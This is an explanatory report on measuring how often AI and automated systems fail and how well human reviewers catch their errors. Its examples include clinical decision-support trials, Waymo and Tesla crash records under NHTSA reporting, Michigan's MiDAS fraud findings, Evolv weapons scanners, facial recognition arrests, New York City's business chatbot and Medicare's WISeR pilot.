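The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024 using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots. More medical knowledge would not have helped much, because the models already recognised nearly all the conditions when they had the full facts. A newer model that asks better questions could help much more, but researchers would need a new trial to measure how much. The participants were also acting out a written case. Someone with a real headache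 might describe it better, or might describe it worse because they were frightened.

### Clinicians shown wrong answers

A biased AI model can mislead even clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge from written cases and chest X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points.

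The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on, which could reveal that it had used something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, though the experiment did not rule out a benefit of up to 7 points from the heat maps.

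Explanations in words may help more than heat maps. In the radiology experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), explanations of the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians find and correct a language model's errors.

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output, and an experiment with radiologists provides one of the clearest measurements of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

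| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of these mammograms right, and the triage calculation assumed that staff would catch half of the system's misses.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o on six written cases. About 70% consulted it. Those given advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given advice without errors.

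A warning at the right moment may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberately inserted serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light would probably help less in practice, because other models may detect errors inserted by researchers more easily than those language models tend to make themselves.

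Some checks by specialists have gone better. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists reported clinically significant made-up statements in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical AI system. They usually noticed such statements, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. However, the 6.5% comes from their own reports, so it leaves out any made-up statements they missed.

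### Software that checks the clinician

The clinician can also make the decision while the software looks for mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built such a tool, AI Consult, on GPT-4o. It reads the notes as the clinician writes them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before going on, but is free to reject the advice.

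In 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits.

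OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the physicians, took part in the analysis and employed seven of the 18 authors. Its involvement is less worrying because the physicians rated the notes blind. A bigger weakness is that they rated notes, not patients. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only a little more often than they would have by chance. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

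The benefit depended heavily on how Penda managed the tool. At first, clinicians who could see the alerts left a red one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Their rate fell to about 20% after Penda made the tool faster, appointed coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower in the first month, which could be chance, and 12.7% lower afterwards.

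A second trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed the patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. It failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other. The two groups drew different numbers of patients from each clinic. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%, with a margin of error from a 45% cut to an 8% increase.

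The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, and estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician credits the tool with helping to catch a baby's heart defect, but a trial of this size can't show how often that happens. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial.

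Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They considered 92% of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. The main problem was too little trust in good advice, the reverse of automation bias. An alert prevents harm only if the clinician acts on it, so software that checks people's work also needs to be tested together with the people who use it.

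### When a pair beats the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with non-generative AI. It expressed differences in performance in standard deviations because the experiments used different units. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

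This fits the formula for the error rate of a person and system working as a pair. A person improves on the system only by overruling it more often when it is wrong than when it is right, and someone who is better at the task is more likely to recognize whether it is right or wrong.

The same researchers now run *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find new studies and update the results. The October 2026 edition covers 420 papers on generative AI. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. But almost all the studies are different from those in the first analysis, so the agreement between the two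 analyses is good evidence that the pattern is real.

Pairs also did better when the person and the AI took different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this. If dividing the task did help, then dividing the work, as the pharmacy could with children's liquid medicines, might work better than having a person review everything.

As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and in those tasks a person who reviews all of the AI's output is likely to lower average performance. That alone does not justify removing the person from high-stakes work, because a pharmacist who wrongly changes a few harmless prescriptions may also stop a fatal one. These experiments measured average performance, so keeping the pharmacist for this reason requires separate evidence that pharmacists do stop fatal prescriptions.

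### What to demand before counting a human check

A reviewer should demand a catch rate measured on the people who will do the job, using the same screens and handling as many cases per hour as they will in practice. Few experiments come close to this. A doctor reading written cases, for example, has no other patients waiting, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised trials of diagnostic support from language models have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations.

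The test should use errors that the system really makes and report a separate catch rate for the most harmful kinds. Errors should also be rare in the test. In the experiments with planted errors, between a third and a half of the suggestions were typically wrong, which gives people a reason to stay alert. At the triage service, a system that just met its limit would miss one emergency in about 50,000 calls. Staff who have seen thousands of correct decisions in a row may no longer be looking for a wrong one.

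Errors that rare would take too long to occur naturally in a test, so the tester has to plant more of them. The triage service could add old cases with altered decisions to the staff's normal work, at a rate of one in 200, without putting any caller at risk. Presenting 100 planted errors at that rate would take about five weeks. If staff caught 60 of them, the service could claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 51% of such errors, but if they caught 50, it could claim only 41%. Repeating the test at a lower rate of planted errors would show whether the catch rate falls as errors become rarer. The tester should also count the correct decisions that staff overturn.

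The same requirement applies to a driver who supervises a car's software or an officer who approves targets that a program suggests. Until someone has measured the catch rate, the cautious assumption is that it is zero. That assumption would lower the triage system's limit from 4 missed emergencies in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

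## Accident records of driverless and driver-assistance cars

Road traffic provides evidence on a far larger scale than experiments with planted errors, which cover a few hundred cases at a time. Thousands of cars now drive themselves on public streets, and US regulators require companies to report their crashes.

The reports cover two kinds of system. An automated driving system does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain), as in the driverless taxis of Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. A driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to watch the road constantly and take over when it errs. Tesla's Autopilot and the system it sells to car owners as Full Self-Driving (FSD) are both driver assistance. The crash record of a driver-assistance system reflects the software and the driver together, so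 it can't show how the software would perform alone.

### What companies must report

Federal vehicle standards are written for vehicles with human drivers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, therefore relies on investigations and recalls to judge automated vehicles. It learns of crashes through a reporting order it first issued in 2021.

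The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as any physical impact with a road user or property that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. A car that touches nothing still counts as involved if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision. The company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so it can't leave out crashes in which the software gave up control just before impact.

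Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit. For driverless cars, they also have five days to report a crash after which a vehicle needs towing, and they report most crashes with lesser damage monthly. The duty to report begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the account. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully can be fined $27,874 a day per violation, up to about $139 million.

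NHTSA expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). A report doesn't mean the software was at fault, since another driver may have run into the car while the system was on.

### Crashes without mileage

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. A company with 100 crashes may be safer than one with 20 if its cars drove ten times as far.

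Crash counts are also hard to compare, because a maker that collects less data will report fewer crashes and look safer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that makers of driver-assistance systems may never learn of some crashes, because customers own the cars and many models record or transmit little.

In spring 2026, members of the public and industry groups asked NHTSA to require reporting of mileage and near misses, and independent verification, but it declined. The agency described its crash-reporting order as an "early-warning mechanism" and said that verification would delay reports. It can demand mileage during an investigation, and it checks for missing reports against police records, news stories and complaints. This approach is reasonable for finding defects, since one car driving into floodwater is enough reason to ask questions,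 but nobody can calculate a failure rate from the resulting data. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* quotes an agency plan to consider requiring companies to report fleet sizes and mileage under a future regulation.

Even when mileage is known, comparison with human drivers is difficult. Police records omit many minor crashes and about 32% of those that injure someone. Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or vehicles are counted. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so 3.3 is the fair benchmark. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would look almost twice as dangerous if its rate were compared with 1.9.

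### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with police-recorded crashes of human drivers in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not uncertainty in the human rate. The last column applies the zero-failure rule to the human rate.

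| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) | Miles without one needed to show a rate no worse than human drivers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) | 14 million |
| Death | about 3, at the national average | not published separately | – | 275 million |

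Waymo did this analysis itself, using a method its staff have published in peer-reviewed papers. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered the first 56.7 million miles. Outsiders can't verify the mileage, but they can check the crash counts, because Waymo lists the NHTSA report for each crash and faces penalties for leaving crashes out of those reports.

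The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police records. Across 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The second comparison partly addresses the objection that Waymo's new cars are being compared with older ones.

The injury benchmark includes a correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, and its human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. But the human rate would have to be about 5.6 times too high to erase the improvement, and none of these problems is likely to cause an error that large. The evidence is now enough to conclude that Waymo's cars have fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes than the average driver on the city streets where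 they operate. How they compare with a sober, attentive driver is less certain, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers drive.

Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than the average human driver would have a 15% chance of having none.

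The evidence on deaths is thin. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistical test. It has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the simulation reproduces the road.

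The comparison also leaves out any crash in which a Waymo car touched nothing, because police records don't count such vehicles as involved. If a Waymo car stops in a bad place and two other cars collide while avoiding it, Waymo may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but the crash won't affect the figures in the table.

### School buses, floodwater and roadworks

Waymo's figures pool every version of its software, so a fault introduced by one update may not show up in them. In August 2025 the company released an update that changed how its cars predict the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software had classed the cars as blocking the bus. Waymo's account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), lists 12 police citations and no collisions. The company had updated all 3,067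 affected cars by 17 November and filed a recall in December.

The violations continued, and Austin's school district, which documented 19 over the school year, asked Waymo to stop driving when pupils travel. Atlanta's schools reported six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents came after the update. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March.

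In one of the later cases, a human error led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus. On 12 January 2026, the car correctly stopped for the bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) says that the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, so Waymo may be no worse than other traffic in this respect. Comparing them would require counting how many stopped buses each group meets, which mileage doesn't show.

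These violations did not affect Waymo's crash rates, because no car hit anyone. The evidence for them came from Waymo's monitoring, police citations and the schools, whose buses can carry cameras that film passing cars.

Other faults appeared on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent fix. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs marking closed ramps. Waymo responded by restricting freeway driving, according to NHTSA. In both cases it narrowed the operational design domain until the software could handle the conditions. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had provided little evidence of how the cars would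 handle freeway roadworks.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla designed Autopilot's steering feature for attentive drivers on motorways, but the software let people use it on other roads. NHTSA began investigating in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had found 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. It had also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a part. The agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for how much control it took over.

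In December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an update with more warnings and checks. NHTSA opened an inquiry into this remedy the following April. Updated cars had continued to crash, and part of the remedy required owners to opt in and could easily be reversed by drivers. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into Waymo's remedy as well.

The inquiry examined both the software and the driver who is supposed to step in when it fails. More warnings help only if they bring the driver's attention back in time, and whether they do has to be measured.

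### Tesla's own figures

In its safety report for the third quarter of 2024, Tesla gave a rate of one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.29 million miles without it, compared with a national average of one per 670,000 miles. On these figures, cars using Autopilot crash about a tenth as often per mile as the average car.

Much of that difference comes from what each figure counts. Tesla mainly counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national average covers all crashes that police record. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of those. If the average is limited to such crashes, it becomes one per 3.7 million miles, and Autopilot's advantage shrinks from more than tenfold to less than twofold. (One mismatch may work against Tesla. If the national figure counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles, it makes the average driver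 look safer than Tesla's measure would.)

Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids that problem, but drivers use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile even without it. Drivers may also switch it off when conditions get difficult, and the next miles count as manual driving. To separate these effects, an outsider would need crash and mileage figures for each type of road, like those Waymo publishes for each district. NHTSA also found that Tesla misses some crashes, for example when a damaged car can't transmit data.

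### Full Self-Driving and the robotaxis

Tesla's FSD extends driver assistance to city streets. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating it in about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A second investigation, a year later, covered 2.88 million cars. According to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), an article by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, NHTSA had 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or changing into oncoming lanes. These included 14 crashes, which injured 23 people. The second investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall if NHTSA finds an unreasonable risk.

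In June 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into a crash in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. According to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026), the driver had told police that driver assistance was on. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths in the federal records.

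Independent researchers often can't work out what happened from these records, because a company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of the crash. NHTSA can still read the full report. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla withheld details of a crash that killed a man.

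On 3 September 2026 Tesla started commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a driverless car with no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). On 9 October the agency began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three social media videos as evidence and no crashes. The agency had not yet decided whether to investigate.

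Miles driven with FSD under supervision are weak evidence of a robotaxi's reliability, because a driver was there to correct the software. A driverless fleet needs its own record, which doesn't take long to build for common outcomes. If 1,000 Cybercabs each drove 100 miles a day without a crash that set off an airbag, within three weeks there would be enough data to show that they did no worse on this measure than human drivers in Waymo's cities. The same test would take about five months for serious injuries and seven and a half years for deaths.

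### What other sectors lack

Waymo's record is enough to settle some questions because the company operates in a limited set of places, counts its miles and has to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can demand further evidence. Tesla has nearly the same duty to report serious crashes involving its driver assistance to NHTSA, but drivers use the system in a much wider range of conditions, and there are no public figures for its mileage by type of road. Outsiders therefore can't establish a failure rate for Autopilot, although NHTSA could still identify a defect in it.

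Hospitals can readily count exposures because their software logs every patient and every alarm, but they have more trouble noticing failures. A car crash leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report, while a patient whose sepsis the alarm missed may look like any other patient who got worse. Someone has to go back through the records to find such cases, as the researchers who tested Epic's alarm did.

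Legal research tools have a broad scope, and there is no public count of the questions they are asked. Their vendors have no comparable duty to report false answers. An opposing lawyer or a judge may spot an invented case, but a misstated ruling from a real case is easier to miss.

Welfare agencies know how many decisions their systems make, but they learn of errors largely from people who appeal, and many people who are wrongly refused may not appeal. Outside investigators, such as Michigan's state auditor in the unemployment case, can also lack the leverage NHTSA has over carmakers, which risk a fine for each day they withhold a crash report.

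## Investigations of AI in public services, policing and security screening

No rule like NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires benefits agencies to report false fraud accusations or police forces to report mistaken arrests. Most of what outsiders know about failures in these fields comes from auditors, journalists, lawyers and campaigners who examined one system at a time, usually after people had complained. Amsterdam is an exception because it tested a welfare-fraud model before deciding whether to rely on it.

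### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In late 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. MiDAS was rule-based automation, not a model trained on data. Programmers determined which kinds of conflict in a claim it could judge, and the agency later explained that it couldn't rule on some kinds of false statement in pandemic claims because nobody had programmed it to (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023). An assessor would still test it as they would a trained model, by comparing its decisions with the right ones.

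Beforehand, the state offered a design aim for the $47 million system. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) cites a state report that described it as designed to work efficiently and without human intervention. Until August 2015, the agency let the system make fraud findings on its own. The penalties were four times the sum in dispute, the highest in the country. The agency collected them from people's wages and tax refunds.

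Local reporters, the state's Auditor General and eventually the agency itself examined the results. According to FOX 17, MiDAS had approved and paid benefits, then reversed its own approvals and accused the recipients of misrepresentation. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in less than two years, and that 93% of those the state reviewed were wrong. That figure covers findings made by the computer, according to the Associated Press (2017). The state's completed review in 2017 also covered cases in which staff had played some part, and about 44% of those findings were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but an error rate of 44% is far too high for accusations of fraud.

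The 93% figure is the share of MiDAS's fraud accusations that were false, so it doesn't show how much real fraud the system missed. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. The remaining 92% is close to the 93% figure, but appeals are weaker evidence because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Many of the accused could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly.

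After August 2015 the agency required a person to verify each fraud finding. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. Government Technology reports that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before they stopped the automatic findings. The agency would not say whether importing records from its 30-year-old mainframe caused the fault. Finding the cause might have taken months, but a clerk could have discovered the problem by checking 20 accusations, because at an error rate of 93% about 19 of them would have been false.

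### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. The BBC reported that the company had claimed its scanners could detect all weapons. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* adds that Evolv promised the scanners would ignore harmless items, such as laptops and water bottles, and would cut staffing costs by 70%.

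Evolv commissioned a test of its scanner from a sports-security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi and published a version of the report. In 2022 the BBC obtained the full version and reported that the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With so few trials, the true miss rate for such knives could have been anywhere from about 22% to 63%, but any rate in that range contradicts a claim to detect all weapons. The published version left this result out. Evolv argued that publicising a scanner's weaknesses helps attackers. That is a reason to show the full results only to buyers, in confidence, but buyers who see only the favourable part can't judge the product.

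The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, took up the case in November 2024, alleging that the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing. According to the complaint, staff then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a false-alarm rate of 50%. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, quotes the FTC's view that calling the product a weapons detector instead of a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction". The scanners react only to metal, so they could not have detected a non-metallic weapon at any setting.

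New York City tried the scanners in its subway for 30 days in the summer of 2024. The police reported 2,749 scans, which produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives but no guns. Only about 4% of scans set off a false alarm, but 91% of alarms were false because, as in disease screening, few of the people checked had what the scanners were meant to detect. The police did not say how many of the knives were illegal to carry. The pilot also couldn't measure how many weapons the scanners missed, which would have required searching people who set off no alarm or sending testers through with hidden weapons.

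Evolv settled with the FTC without admitting wrongdoing. The order bars it from making unsupported claims about detection and lets certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The FTC can act when a company's evidence doesn't support its claims. But the order sets no minimum detection rate, so each school still has to decide how many missed knives it can accept.

### Facial recognition in policing

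Police use facial recognition to suggest who a person in an image might be. The software compares the image with a database, often of arrest photographs, and returns the most similar faces.

The laboratory evidence for face recognition is strong. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested searches of a database of about 12 million people, and the best software failed to find the right person in only 0.2% of searches. Those searches mostly used posed photographs, similar to those in the database, and the person was always there to be found. A security camera may record a face from above, in poor light, and the culprit may not be in the database because they have never been arrested. If the culprit is missing and the software wrongly accepts one stranger in a million, a search of ten million photographs still returns about ten people, all of them innocent.

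Error rates can also differ between groups. NIST found in 2019 that many face recognition programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, although the differences were small in some of the best programs. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use to search their national database. According to police and crime commissioners quoted in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026), the laboratory found that the software was more likely to match black and Asian people wrongly in some circumstances. The commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case. Gould, a lawyer, says that police wrongly arrested his client after a wrong match of this kind.

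In the United States, civil-liberties groups and defendants' lawyers have done most of the investigating. ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* counts the known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition, including that of Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* reports that a bank investigator matched her face to security footage of a fraud in Maryland and gave her name to the police, who obtained warrants. She had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Randal Reid of Georgia spent nearly a week in jail because of a match in Louisiana, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the sheriff's office there paid $200,000 to settle.

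In June 2026 Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, sued over his arrest in a case where facial recognition software had given a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. A similarity score measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person, which also depends on how many other people were searched and whether the culprit was among them. The ACLU of Florida, which represents Dillon, says police knew that the suspect was a regular at a restaurant five hours from Dillon's home and that a search of licence-plate cameras had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby, but left both facts out of the warrant application. If these allegations are true, police already had evidence that could have exposed the mistake.

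Police forces often describe a facial recognition match as only a lead, which leaves officers responsible for checking it. Orlando's written policy says so, yet its officers put a man named Burgess in a photo line-up after a match with a decades-old mugshot. Right on Crime's *When Technology Gets It Wrong* reports that a hotel employee picked him out and that the state attorney later dropped the case. This kind of line-up is a weak check because the software matched Burgess on his resemblance to the person in the image, and a witness may pick him for the same reason. Checks that don't depend on appearance, such as finding out where the person was that day, are much better at ruling out a lookalike.

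### New York City's chatbot for businesses

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners with city rules. The Mayor's Office announced it as a pilot in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), and in the same statement promised a framework for evaluating AI tools. The public could therefore use the chatbot before the city had written that framework.

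Officials expressed confidence without giving an error rate. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes a recorded panel where New York City's small-business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned the Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," Kim said. A contractor on the project recalled that Kim's team always asked how to "get to yes", and that the team worked through concerns without letting them slow things down.

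Reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's chatbot in early 2024. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* cites two of its answers: that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, and that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Both practices are illegal in New York.

The city kept the chatbot online but relabeled it "a beta product" and told users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice (THE CITY, 2024). The warning may have reduced the city's liability, but it defeated most of the tool's purpose. A shopkeeper who asks whether cash-only sales are legal wants legal advice, and saves no time if they have to look up the rule anyway.

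The New York City Comptroller (2026), the city's chief auditor, examined the whole online portal, on which the city had spent $100 million. The auditors concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. By then the city had a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who decided in January 2026 to shut the chatbot down, mainly to save money. It had stayed in service for almost two years after the first reports of unlawful advice. Building the chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026).

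Neither the reporters nor the auditors gave a rate of wrong answers, but the city could have measured one before launch. City lawyers could have written 300 questions with agreed answers on common subjects such as wages, tenancies and licences. If the chatbot had answered all 300 correctly, the city could have claimed an error rate below 1% on questions of that kind. Several wrong answers would have shown the city which subjects to exclude.

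### Medicare's prior-authorisation pilot

Medicare is the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and some people with disabilities. In January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. For 13 services, such as steroid injections in the spine, doctors there must either request approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment. In each state, a private company uses AI to assess the requests, and CMS pays the company a share of the spending it prevents. CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud or misuse. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* notes that Medicare's spending on one of them, skin substitutes for wounds, had risen by nearly 700% in two years.

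Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center say that little is known about how accurate AI is at this task, and that the limited evidence suggests it leads to more denials. CMS required applicants to have experience with such technology, which is evidence about the companies more than about the software. About a month before the start, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was neither complete nor fully tested. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval protected patients from wrongful denials but meant that Ohio's reviews would initially prevent no waste.

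These details come from records that EFF obtained by suing CMS. In October 2026, EFF published more than 800 further pages, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026) describe in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. Reporters, hospitals and a US senator have also collected evidence.

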